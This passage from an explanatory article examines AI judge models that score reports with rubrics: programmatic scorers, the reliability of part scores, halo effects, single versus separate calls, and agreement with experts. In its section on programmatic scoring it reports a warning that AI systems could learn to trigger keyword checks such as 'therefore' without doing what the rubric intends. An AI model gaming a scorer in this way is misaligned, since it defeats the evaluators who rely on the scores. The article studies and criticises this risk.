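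Dhole and colleagues didn't test much of this flexibility. In their experiments, the program has one function for each broad quality, such as accuracy or coherence, and adds the results with equal weights. Conditions can apply only within a single function. They also wrote one set of programs for each dataset, not for each question.

Three leading models each wrote three versions of the program for each dataset, some with access to standard text-processing tools. The measure was how often the better of two answers got the higher score:

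| Dataset | GPT-5.5 choosing directly, no rubric | Judge model with a written rubric | Nine programs, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 64% | 52% | 40% to 53% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 90% | 76% | 67% to 91% |
| HelpSteer (general answers) | 79% | 62% | 58% to 75% |

The best program beat the written rubric on all three datasets, but picking the best of nine after seeing the results makes the programs look better than they are. On HealthBench, most of the nine did no better than chance. The judge applying the written rubric was also fairly weak. On ArgQuality, a different small model reached 90% when it scored each quality from 1 to 10, but 65% when it gave yes/no verdicts, largely because of ties. The programs were much faster than the judge, and one set ran about 192 times as fast.

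Anyone can inspect a program to see exactly how it reached a score, which is an advantage over a judge model, but the inspection can reveal flaws. The program that GPT-5.5 wrote for judging arguments lists words such as "because", "therefore" and "for example" as signs of premises, conclusions and evidence. Another program set the maximum accuracy score at 20, although its positive parts added up to only 19. A bus report full of "therefore" could do well on the first program even if its recommendation contradicted its own figures. Dhole and colleagues warn that AI systems could learn to trigger such checks without doing what the rubric intends.

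## When does a breakdown tell you more than one score?

However the council combines its verdicts, it can also report them in groups, with one part score for evidence, another for presentation, and so on. The breakdown is useful only if it reflects real strengths and weaknesses. Part scores can differ by chance, or a halo effect can make them all look alike.

### Two scores for a legal answer

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, evaluated AI-written answers to 224 questions about American law. Lawyers wrote each question along with a reference answer, which separated the required information from helpful extras such as supporting cases. The team's method, DeCE, gives every AI answer two scores:

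- For precision, a judge model lists the rules, conditions and legal authorities in the AI's answer and checks whether the reference answer supports each one.
- For recall, the judge turns the required information into yes/no criteria and checks which of them the AI's answer meets.

In their example, about medical malpractice suits in Minnesota, the reference answer supports four of the six elements in the AI's answer, so its precision is .67. The AI's answer meets three of the four criteria, so its recall is .75.

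The same judge model also gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of five AI systems, with an average of 3.56 and the top grade on 71.3% of its answers. A Llama model the team had trained on legal texts got the top grade on only 17%. The separate recall and precision scores make the choice less obvious. Gemini's answers usually contained everything required, with a median recall of about 1, but their median precision was only about .42. The legal model had the highest median precision, about .50, but lower recall. A lawyer who checks every authority anyway might prefer Gemini's answers, while one without time to check might prefer the legal model's.

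The grading instructions may explain part of the difference, because they reserved the top grade for answers that included everything required. Gemini's precision is also probably higher than the measured .42. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a legal question can have several valid lines of argument, but DeCE counts a correct authority as unsupported if the lawyers didn't list it. Longer answers have more chances to lose points this way.

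DeCE's scores can also show which kinds of questions get worse answers. On basic legal concepts, average recall was .87 and precision .55, but on requests for a specific source they were .57 and .37. Answers about Ohio law had very high recall (.98), while answers about Minnesota law scored badly on both measures. The breakdown by state is less reliable because it divides the 224 questions into 14 groups averaging 16 each, so a few hard questions could account for a poor result.

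According to Yu and colleagues, DeCE agreed with four legal experts much better than the single grade did, with a correlation of .78 against .35. But the experts also scored precision and recall, on 100 answers. The researchers combined the two into F2, or 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight. They chose F2 partly because DeCE's recall agreed with the experts better than its precision did.

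The experts also gave single grades to GPT-4o's answers, using the same instructions as the judge. The judge's single grades correlated with theirs at .59, and DeCE's scores at .46. So each method agreed better with experts who marked the same way. Only one expert marked each answer, so we can't tell from this study how well two experts would have agreed under either scheme.

DeCE's advantage over GPTScore, an older method, seems to come mainly from its written list of what each answer had to contain. Both methods score precision and recall separately, but GPTScore asks a judge model for the two scores directly, without writing criteria for each question. It matched DeCE on precision, with a correlation of .69 for both, but did much worse on recall, at .56 against .80. DeCE's criteria needed little correction. Lawyers reviewed all 979, changed 117, rejected 7 and added 20.

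### Which criteria do judges dispute?

A breakdown can also reveal problems with the judging. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply ResearcherBench's 931 criteria to reports from three AI research systems. They disagreed on 21.5% of the 2,793 verdicts. The researchers then sorted the criteria by keywords in their wording:

| Kind of criterion | Verdicts compared | Share on which the judges disagreed |
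|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

A criterion can belong to more than one category. The critical analysis result is the most useful because it has both a high rate and a fair number of verdicts. The enumeration rate comes from four disagreements and the quantitative rate from eleven, so either could easily be due to chance. Given these results, the council has reason to have a person check the verdicts on analysis before those on whether a topic appears.

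In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini said yes and Claude said no. Gemini also gave all three systems higher average scores, by .04 to .15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but both judges ranked the systems in the same order. They agreed much less on single questions, ranking the three reports identically on 15 of the 65, when random rankings would match on about 11.

Separate verdicts can expose a flaw in one criterion that a good average hides. On university chemistry answers, Gemini agreed with the teaching assistants on 81% of verdicts overall. It agreed on 31 of 32 answers for one criterion, but on only 5 of 32 for another, which gave credit for a partial explanation. The rubric also had a criterion for a full explanation, and the assistants probably ticked "partial" only when a student hadn't earned "full". A judge that saw only the partial criterion would lack that information.

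Rao and Callison-Burch also used failed criteria as feedback. They had a small Llama model write peer reviews of ten papers and graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews averaged .47. After another model rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria, they averaged .85, about the same as with an expert's instruction (.82). With a different grader, the average rose less, from .58 to .74. They didn't test using only an overall score as feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the breakdown.

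### How many verdicts does a part score need?

Suppose the council writes a longer rubric, with 20 criteria in five groups of four. The formula for the reliability of several readers' pooled marks, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also works for criteria, if each criterion is an equally good sign of the same quality. With an invented but reasonable reliability of .25 for one verdict, the results are:

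| Number of verdicts | Reliability of their total |
|---|---|
| 1 | .25 |
| 4 | .57 |
| 12 | .80 |
| 20 | .87 |

The total of all 20 verdicts would be fairly dependable, but a part score based on four would not, because at a reliability of .57, 43% of its variation between reports is error. If one report gets three out of four for evidence and another gets two, the council shouldn't conclude much from the difference. Raising all five part scores to a reliability of .80 would take 12 criteria each, or 60 in total. ResearcherBench has about 14 criteria per question, which on the same assumption is enough for one dependable score but not for several.

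Asking the judge the same four questions again would not solve this, because four criteria are only a small sample of what "evidence" could mean. A report might happen to do well on those four and badly on four others that an equally good author of criteria would have written.

### When the total is the better guide to a part

A part score with low reliability might still be worth reporting if it contains information that the total doesn't. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005) proposes guidelines for deciding when to report part scores, or "subscores", in educational tests. The guidelines depend on the true score, which is the average a report would get over many equally good sets of criteria.

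There are two ways to estimate a report's true score for evidence. One is to use its part score for evidence. The other is to use its total, because reports that are good in other ways tend to have good evidence too. Haberman's test, as testing specialists now apply it, is to report the part score only if

reliability of the part > (correlation between the true part and true total scores)² × reliability of the total

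The left side measures how accurately the part score predicts the part's true score, and the right side measures how accurately the total score predicts it. Both run from 0 to 1.

If the true scores for evidence and for the whole report correlate at .9, the right side is .81 × .87, or .70. That is more than the evidence score's .57, so the total is a better guide to the report's evidence. If they correlate at .6, the right side is .36 × .87, or .31, and the council should report the evidence score. The two sides are equal at a correlation of about .81.

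This calculation is simplified because the figure of .87 assumes that all 20 criteria measure one quality, but a correlation of .6 between a part and the total means that they don't. If the five groups were equally related to one another, the total's reliability would be about .84 in the first case and .71 in the second. The right side would then be .68 and .25 respectively, and the council would make the same choices.

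*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives the example of Mary, an imaginary candidate who takes a test for future primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. She scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. The mathematics score has a reliability of .85, so the estimate of her true mathematics score moves 85% of the way from the average to her result: 19.4 + .85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1. An estimate from her total uses a constant of .31, calculated from the test data: 19.4 + .31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3. A tutor who saw only the total would therefore think Mary's mathematics was nearly average.

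Mathematics was the only subject on this test whose part score was worth reporting:

| Subject | Reliability of the part score | How accurately the total predicts the part | Report the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | .71 | .72 | no |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | yes |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | no |
| Science | .72 | .79 | no |

These results are fairly typical. According to Sinharay and colleagues, a survey of 25 operational tests found 16 with no part score worth reporting, and several of those tests reported part scores anyway. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest* (Benton, 2012) concludes that in a 180-mark test, a part worth fewer than 30 marks is hardly worth reporting, and that 50 or 60 marks may be necessary. Most groups of criteria in a rubric for one report are far smaller, though an exam mark and a verdict on a report may not carry the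 same amount of information.

Experts can also list more qualities than the scores can distinguish. Sinharay and colleagues describe a test of computer and information skills whose designers identified seven areas of performance. When researchers analysed the scores, they found only one underlying factor, so the test reports a single score. Lai and colleagues found something similar with organisation and voice in school essays. A rubric with separate headings for insight, depth and analysis could easily have the same problem.

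Part scores are more reliable when each measures something narrow. Sinharay and colleagues mention a personality questionnaire whose 30 scales have an average reliability of .75 with only eight questions each. Each scale covers one narrow trait, whereas "mathematics" covers algebra, geometry and reading charts. A part score for whether a report's sources exist might therefore need only a handful of criteria, while one for the quality of its analysis would need many more.

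The council could also combine the two estimates in an augmented part score, which gives weight to both the part and the total. A surprisingly low evidence score would then move partway towards what the rest of the report would predict. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, found that augmented scores were more often worth reporting than plain ones. But augmented scores are harder to explain, because improving a report's structure would also change its evidence score.

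However unreliable the part score for accuracy is, the council can still use a verdict to correct a single mistake, such as a wrong cost figure, because it can check the figure itself. The test matters when someone uses a few verdicts to make a general claim, such as that an AI system is weak at handling evidence.

### Does a judge model score each part separately?

The calculations above also assume that the judge judges each part on its own merits. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli tested this by treating 12 judge models the way exam boards treat human markers. The audit covers 2,377 public essays. 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam at the end of secondary school, with marks from 0 to 200 on each of five qualities. The other 1,400 are in English and come from ASAP, an older public collection. Each judge scored each essay three times, except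 that one model became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

The judges differed most in severity, meaning how strict a marker is on average. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000 points, the most lenient judge gave 30 points more than the human markers did, and the strictest gave 189 fewer. That 219-point spread is about 44 points on each of the five qualities, or slightly more than one full step on the exam's scale. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and strictest judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters for each set of essays differed by about 1%.

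Correlations don't show how strict a judge is, because taking 189 points off every essay doesn't change their order. All 12 judges correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56. If the council scores one report with one judge and the next report with another, a drop in the evidence score may only mean that the second judge is stricter. Even upgrading a judge can cause such a drop, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking for one overall score instead of five also changed how strict the judges were, by up to 0.79 standard deviations, making some stricter and others more lenient.

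Checking the judges' consistency wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Nine of the 12 reached a reliability of .80 after scoring once, and the other three after scoring twice. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made a judge more stable, but it still agreed with human markers less well than a second human did. Measuring a judge's average error against human marks on 100 essays and subtracting it from the judge's scores helped more. This reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160, which is still large.

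A judge that was equally strict on all five qualities would leave the pattern of an essay's strengths and weaknesses intact. A halo, which Lai and colleagues found in human raters, would blur it. Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's estimated quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the quality being marked, then measured residual halo as how strongly the remaining differences correlated across qualities. A judge has high residual halo if, when it scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar, it also tends to do so on argument, organisation and the other qualities.

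Sunkavalli had planned the main analyses before collecting the data, including a comparison between the judges' halo and that of trained human raters. The result seemed to go against the judges, but the two groups had marked different essays on different qualities. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters, and the result reversed:

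| Comparison | Residual halo of judge models | Residual halo of human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Portuguese essays, humans on English ones | .26 on average | .15 on average |
| Both on the first English set | .19 (median) | .36 and .47 |
| Both on the second English set | .37 (median) | .53 and .59 |

The human raters' marks were the same in both analyses, but their residual halo rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59. This is probably because the second analysis estimated each essay's quality from the marks of 11 judge models and only two humans. If a human rater liked an essay more than the models did, that rater's marks would be higher than predicted on every quality, and the analysis would count this as halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judge models have more halo than people. That seems right, because both comparisons have problems, and Sunkavalli ran the second only after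 a reviewer had questioned the first.

In the audit, scoring each quality separately reduced halo for five of six judges tested. In most of the study, a judge scored all five qualities in one call, meaning one request to the model. For 125 of the Portuguese essays, six of the cheaper judges also scored each quality in its own call. Median residual halo was .31 with a single call and .16 with separate calls.

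Sunkavalli added this test after the planned study. Scores from separate calls have separate random errors, which would lower the correlations between them even if the halo stayed the same. The test also measured halo but not whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. A residual halo of .16 suggests that some of the effect survives separate calls, as it may have with Lai's single-quality raters.

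### One call or many?

A judge can read a whole rubric in one call and still return a verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive judge models with the whole rubric in one call and with a separate call for each criterion. They used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, all with human judgments. The texts included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

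The main question was whether decision models could replace judge models. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, so it is much cheaper. In both setups, each of the two decision models was significantly less accurate than the judge models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The judge models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

This is only indirect evidence about one call against many, but if separate calls were much more accurate, the comparison with the decision models would probably have come out differently. The result is compatible with the fall in halo that Sunkavalli measured, because a judge could make about as many mistakes either way but make more of them in the same direction in a joint call. The council would then lose little by using one call for a total, but would have a good reason to use separate calls to compare a report's strengths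 and weaknesses.

Separate calls don't stop different judges from making the same mistakes. On all seven sets of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. On essays by people learning English, for example, average agreement was .38 among the judges and .18 between the judges and the raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a decision model was confident and wrong, the judge models gave the same wrong answer more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors were independent. The judges used the researchers' versions of these rubrics and the raters used the originals, so the wording may explain part of the gap. Still, agreement among three judge models that a report's analysis is weak is much less convincing than agreement among three people who judged it independently.

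A rubric with 20 criteria takes 20 calls with one judge and 60 with three. The cost rises more slowly than the number of calls, partly because providers can charge less for a document the model has already processed.

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, describe a much more expensive breakdown. SESSE compares two answers in five steps:

1. A judge model chooses the better answer in a set of practice pairs, and the researchers collect its mistakes.
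2. The model turns these mistakes into questions of the form "If this condition applies, which answer is better in this respect?"
3. Software sorts the questions into 25 groups by topic and picks up to ten varied ones from each.
4. The model writes a general description of each group, and merges groups that are nearly the same.
5. For each new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and answers their questions one at a time, and the answer with more votes wins.

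With ten questions per group, SESSE needs about 282 calls for each pair, where an ordinary judge needs one. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 new pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The accuracy figures leave out pairs where SESSE's votes were tied:

| Judge model | One overall choice | SESSE's vote | Pairs with tied votes |
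|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The breakdown didn't improve accuracy for any of the three judges, and for the two weaker ones the loss was statistically significant. The effect also varied widely between kinds of request. On one set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75.9% to 91.5%, because some of the breakdown's questions were specifically about refusing. On a set of safe requests that looked dangerous, it did considerably worse, because it applied the safety questions where they weren't relevant.

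The votes do show which decisions to doubt. On the pairs where SESSE tied, Gemini's single overall choice was right only 69.5% of the time, compared with its usual 94.5%. The votes also helped Lee and colleagues explain why SESSE's choice differed from the single choice. Nearly half of Gemini's disagreements involved two almost equivalent answers, so the benchmark was partly at fault, which a single choice would not have revealed.

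The strongest judge did as well with two questions per group as with ten, so it did not need most of the 282 calls. RewardBench also differs from marking one long report because it tests a choice between two answers. For a long report, a list of 20 good criteria may be enough.

Separate calls cost the council little. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about 4 cents per verdict with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than 1 cent with Gemini 3 Flash when they marked ResearcherBench. At those prices, 20 separate verdicts on the bus report would cost about 80 cents with Claude or 13 cents with Gemini. A developer who scores 100,000 reports during training would pay about $80,000 or $13,000, and so has a much stronger incentive to combine the criteria in one call.

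## Do scores by parts agree better with experts?

The council can afford 20 separate verdicts on its bus report, but they are only worth collecting if they improve on a single score, either by showing what to fix or by producing a total closer to an expert's opinion. Researchers tested several times in 2026 whether scoring by parts brings the total closer to expert opinion. Judge models that scored by parts mostly did no better than those that gave one score using an equally detailed rubric. The results depended on what the researchers split, how the experts had marked, and how much help each judge got.

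### Equal help for both judges

Methods that split a judgement into parts often also give the judge a longer prompt, more calls, or some human scores to learn from. If the judge scoring the whole document gets only a one-line request for a mark out of ten, better results from the splitting method are weak evidence that splitting itself helped.

*HypoEval* (2026) scores a text on several dimensions and combines the results, using 30 human evaluations as a guide. On average, it agreed with human scores and rankings 11.86% better than G-Eval, an older method that gives a judge model the criteria and some evaluation steps but no human scores. The gain could come from splitting the score into dimensions, the 30 human evaluations, or both. Marcheggiani and colleagues reported in September 2026 that splitting brought no gain over a fair baseline without it, and they traced earlier gains to the use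 of human labels.

Using labelled examples to write the questions doesn't guarantee a gain either. SESSE's questions were based on a judge's mistakes on labelled practice pairs, but the method did no better than having the judge make a single choice. Lee and colleagues found that most of the losses on reasoning and coding requests occurred because small questions can't establish whether a program runs or whether a derivation is correct from start to finish.

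Some evidence does favor splitting criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues based their scoring on an earlier framework, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into finer ones and then removes those that overlap or conflict. They report that rubrics refined this way made judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks. Some of the improvement may come from removing bad criteria rather than from splitting broad ones.

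### Splitting an answer into claims

Zhang (2026), in *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges*, gave both kinds of judge the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. Each judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported.

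One judge breaks the candidate into atomic claims, checks each against the reference and then gives its verdict, all in a single call. The other applies a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, with an instruction not to split the answer. Zhang used 200 questions from each of three public test sets, with two candidate answers per question. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the splitting judge first and the holistic judge second:

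| Judge model | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 / 97.0 | 77.8 / 85.0 | 97.5 / 99.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 / 96.8 | 56.5 / 72.0 | 92.8 / 99.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3 / 93.0 | 55.0 / 69.8 | 95.3 / 99.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3 / 96.5 | 70.5 / 72.3 | 98.8 / 99.8 |

The holistic judge did better on ASQA and QAMPARI with every model, although with DeepSeek the differences could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA the splitting judge did as well or slightly better, and its advantage was clear only with Gemini.

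Almost all of the difference on ASQA came from incomplete answers, because both judges recognised nearly every complete one. The totals imply that Opus 4.6 caught about 56% of the incomplete answers when it split them and 70% when it didn't, while GPT-4.1 caught about 14% and 44%. TruthfulQA had no partially supported answers in this test, so the splitting judge could not miss omissions there.

Checking only the claims in an answer misses anything the answer left out. Suppose a reference lists $38 million for electric buses and another $6 million for their chargers, but the bus report gives only the first figure. The splitter extracts that one claim, the reference supports it, and the report passes. FActScore also misses omissions in this way. Zhang's splitting judge could also see the reference and had to give an overall verdict, so it sometimes noticed an omission anyway.

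Splitting the reference should avoid this problem, because the cost of the chargers becomes an item the judge has to look for. Yu and colleagues measure recall in much this way with DeCE. Zhang tested only judges that split the answer and checked the claims in a single call, and doesn't claim that splitting is worse in general.

Zhang also considered whether the splitting judge did worse because of its instructions. The main splitting prompt doesn't mention completeness, which the holistic rubric lists. But Zhang's team wrote three versions of each prompt before running any tests, and one of the other splitting prompts does tell the judge to consider completeness. That prompt scored .78 on ASQA with Opus 4.6, the same as the other splitting prompts, while the three holistic prompts scored .88, .94 and .94. One of the two holistic prompts that scored .94 asks the judge to begin with how well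 the answer covers the reference. Allowing longer outputs didn't help the splitting judge either.

The result also depends on what "supported" means. For a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, one candidate answer is "December 6, 1865". The date is right, but the benchmark labels the answer partially supported because the reference also gives the date when Congress passed the amendment. One of the paper's authors labelled 20 ASQA answers for factual correctness alone and disagreed with the benchmark on nine, all of which the author considered supported.

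Zhang relabelled those nine answers, and the holistic judge still led by 84.2% to 78.0% with Opus 4.6. This is a weak check, because it changed only nine of the 400 labels. If Zhang disagreed with all 200 "incomplete" labels at the same rate, about 180 of them would become "supported", and the judge that overlooked omissions would probably score higher. Before choosing a judge, the council therefore has to decide whether to count a correct but partial answer as a fault, as it surely should when the charger cost is missing.

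The test also differs considerably from scoring a long report, because the answers are short and the incomplete ones come from the benchmark's own data. When Zhang tried 100 ASQA questions with answers that GPT-4.1 wrote, the holistic judge was right 48% of the time and the splitting judge 44%, so neither was very useful.

### A rubric in one call or in pieces

RAND, an American research organisation, tested judge models on longer and more varied work. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared ways of using a rubric against expert scores for 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, records of AI systems trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method puts the instructions, the scoring scale and the text into one call and asks for one score. They split the rubric in one of two ways, depending on the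 task:

- For the biology answers and the DNA records, the judge marked one required element per call as present or absent, and software added up the marks.
- For the essays and the harmful requests, a model turned the rubric into a small tree of criteria and sub-criteria, with weights. The essay tree had two criteria with three sub-criteria each.

The table gives the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale, for the best and worst of five judge models. Lower is better.

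| Task | One call | Split | Models that did better with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 11.9–13.6 | 13.6–18.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8–14.6 | 19.6–38.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Biology answers | 12.0–26.3 | 13.6–15.5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ordering DNA | 3.8–10.5 | 7.6–13.1 | 0 of 5 |

Scoring by parts helped only on the biology answers, where the rubrics had up to 22 items, and only with the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

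The way the experts marked probably explains part of this pattern. The essay experts gave one holistic score from 1 to 6, and three people judged whether each response carried out the harmful request. A tree of sub-criteria measures something different from either. People give an extreme score to a response that plainly refuses or plainly complies, but a weighted tree can easily put it in the middle. The biologists worked from a list of required elements, so marking the elements one by one was closer to what they had done. In DeCE's test, too, each method agreed better with experts who had marked in the same way.

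The weights may also have hurt the tree's results. Dev and colleagues fitted them to 85 artificial examples, which a model had written to match particular scores, and they suspect that their more elaborate methods learned the quirks of this data. HypoEval instead used 30 evaluations by people. The error measure also penalizes strictness, so a tree that scored every essay half a point too low would do badly even if it ranked the essays correctly.

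All five judges were older models, and the researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost. Current judges may handle either method better. But on long lists, splitting helped the weakest models most, so it is unlikely to help stronger judges more.

### Essays and instructions

Huynh and colleagues compared holistic and analytic rubrics using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are also old by now. One of their datasets contains 50 instructions with five AI responses to each. The same three experts gave every response an overall rating from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about whether it met each requirement. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scorers put every pair in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

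| How the judge scored | Human scores used for comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Overall ratings | .536 | .470 |
| Each requirement in its own call | Yes/no answers | .464 | .445 |
| All requirements in one call | Yes/no answers | .167 | .166 |

The single score agreed best with the experts, but the top row compares the judge with the experts' overall ratings and the other rows compare it with their yes/no answers, so the table can't show which method better predicts an expert's overall opinion. Huynh and colleagues suggest that combining the yes/no answers into the share of requirements met lowered agreement, because it gives every requirement the same weight.

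The drop to .167 has a clearer cause. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards yes. When they answered in separate calls, the distribution of their answers was closer to the experts'. This may be a weakness of older models, since Rao and Callison-Burch's main conclusions held whether their three newer judges answered the questions together or separately.

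Adding three scored examples to the undivided judge's prompt also raised its agreement with the overall ratings, from .536 to .585 for GPT-4o and from .470 to .578 for Llama, though neither rise was statistically significant. Comparing a splitting method that uses human scores with an undivided judge that has none therefore probably underrates the undivided judge.

The results on school essays were mixed. On one of three assignments, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores was .437 for the holistic score, .452 to .497 for ideas, organisation, word choice and sentence fluency, and .362 for conventions. On the other two assignments, agreement was .695 and .629 for the holistic score and lower for every separate score. Huynh and colleagues note that the first assignment had the most complicated holistic rubric, so scoring by parts may help most when a single instruction asks the judge to weigh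 many things at once.

The two sets of human essay scores came from different raters using different rubrics. The rubric for separate qualities included conventions such as spelling, which the holistic rubric excluded. Adding examples and context to the analytic prompts improved GPT-4o's agreement on every quality, and most of the improvements were statistically significant. An AI judge can therefore appear worse at scoring parts because its prompt doesn't explain them.

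### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Judges who disagree about a criterion may be reading it differently, so it seems sensible to clarify the disputed criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judge models from three companies. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into smaller criteria. After the judges tried these on practice texts, the editor rewrote up to half of the criteria, starting with those the judges disagreed about most. The editor never saw any human scores.

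The clearest results came from SummEval, a public set of news summaries that experts have rated on four qualities. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .577 | .501 |
| Split into smaller criteria | .556 | .480 |
| Split, with disputed criteria clarified | .646 | .494 |
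| Split, with other criteria clarified | .572 | .516 |

Splitting alone slightly lowered agreement among the judges. Clarifying the disputed criteria then raised it well above its original level, but agreement with the experts hardly changed. Clarifying the same number of other criteria barely changed agreement among the judges but gave the highest agreement with experts. The differences in the right-hand column are small, and none is statistically clear. On medical conversations from HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the standard Han and Kim set in advance.

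Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement among judges can show where a criterion is ambiguous but not which reading the experts had in mind. Suppose judges dispute the council's criterion "readable structure", and the editor rewrites it as "has a summary on the first page". The judges would then agree almost every time, but a report with a bad summary would pass, even though the council wanted a report whose main points are easy to find. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then settling what they mean with a few human labels or the raters' original instructions.

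This study tests splitting less directly than its procedure suggests. In the final scoring of the summaries, a judge saw the list of smaller criteria but gave one score per quality, without separate verdicts to add up. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have interpreted the new wording the same way. The judges also used little or no reasoning.

While checking the judges, Han and Kim found another way that scoring by small criteria can go wrong. A response meets one of the HealthBench criteria only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail but recorded a pass. Criteria that describe something to avoid make this mistake more likely. A single holistic score avoids it because the judge doesn't have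 to record a pass or fail for each criterion.

Judge models can share a standard that differs from the human one even when nobody has edited the rubric. On the essays by English learners that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two of five levels. The three judge models and Jev, one of the decision models, each put at most 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention, but couldn't rule out other causes, such as a general tendency in models to give few top marks.

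### Is an overall rating the right test?

Most of these comparisons treat the human score as the correct answer, which is awkward because experts' own scores can disagree. In Huynh's instruction data, the same experts rated each response overall and answered yes or no for each requirement. Their overall ratings agreed with the share of requirements met at a tau of only .534. A judge model that reproduced all their yes/no answers would therefore have matched their overall ratings about as well as GPT-4o's single score did (.536). More accurate yes/no answers wouldn't fix this, because either the requirements left out something the experts cared about or the experts didn't weight them equally.

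The gap could also come from noise in the overall ratings. If two readers' marks correlate at *r*, a score that perfectly captured what readers have in common would correlate with one reader's marks at only √*r*. For the 53 readers in the 1961 essay study, whose marks correlated at .31, that maximum is .56. It rises to .83 against the average of five such readers. A judge that correlates with one expert at .5 may therefore be close to the maximum, but nobody can tell unless researchers report how well their experts agree with one another.

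Experts also miss errors, so they can rate a flawed document too highly. The peer reviewers who found an average of 2.6 of nine planted errors would have overrated the flawed papers. A checklist that caught all nine would have agreed with those reviewers less than a careless judge would. Agreement with an overall rating is therefore the weakest test in the cases where a checklist is most useful, such as catching a wrong cost on page six.

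Asking people to score each part doesn't necessarily help. In HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot replies with human ratings, ratings for correctness correlated with those for overall helpfulness at .94, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. Correct replies tend to be helpful, but a correlation that high suggests a halo effect, in which raters' overall impression of a reply influences their score for correctness. A judge that accurately assessed correctness alone could therefore agree less with the human ratings. On another set, of long answers to everyday questions, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to predict 68.1% of the human labels. None of the judges that read the answers did significantly better or worse.

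An overall rating is still a reasonable test of a total score. If the council ranks bus reports by their rubric scores and several informed readers, after checking the facts, would consistently rank them differently, the rubric is probably missing something or weighting it badly. Overall ratings are a much weaker test of the individual verdicts, which are best compared with those of an expert who judges the same criterion with the evidence in hand. Some criteria can be checked without an expert's judgment. For example, the city's quotations show whether the report's cost figure is right.

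## What is missed when nobody judges the whole?

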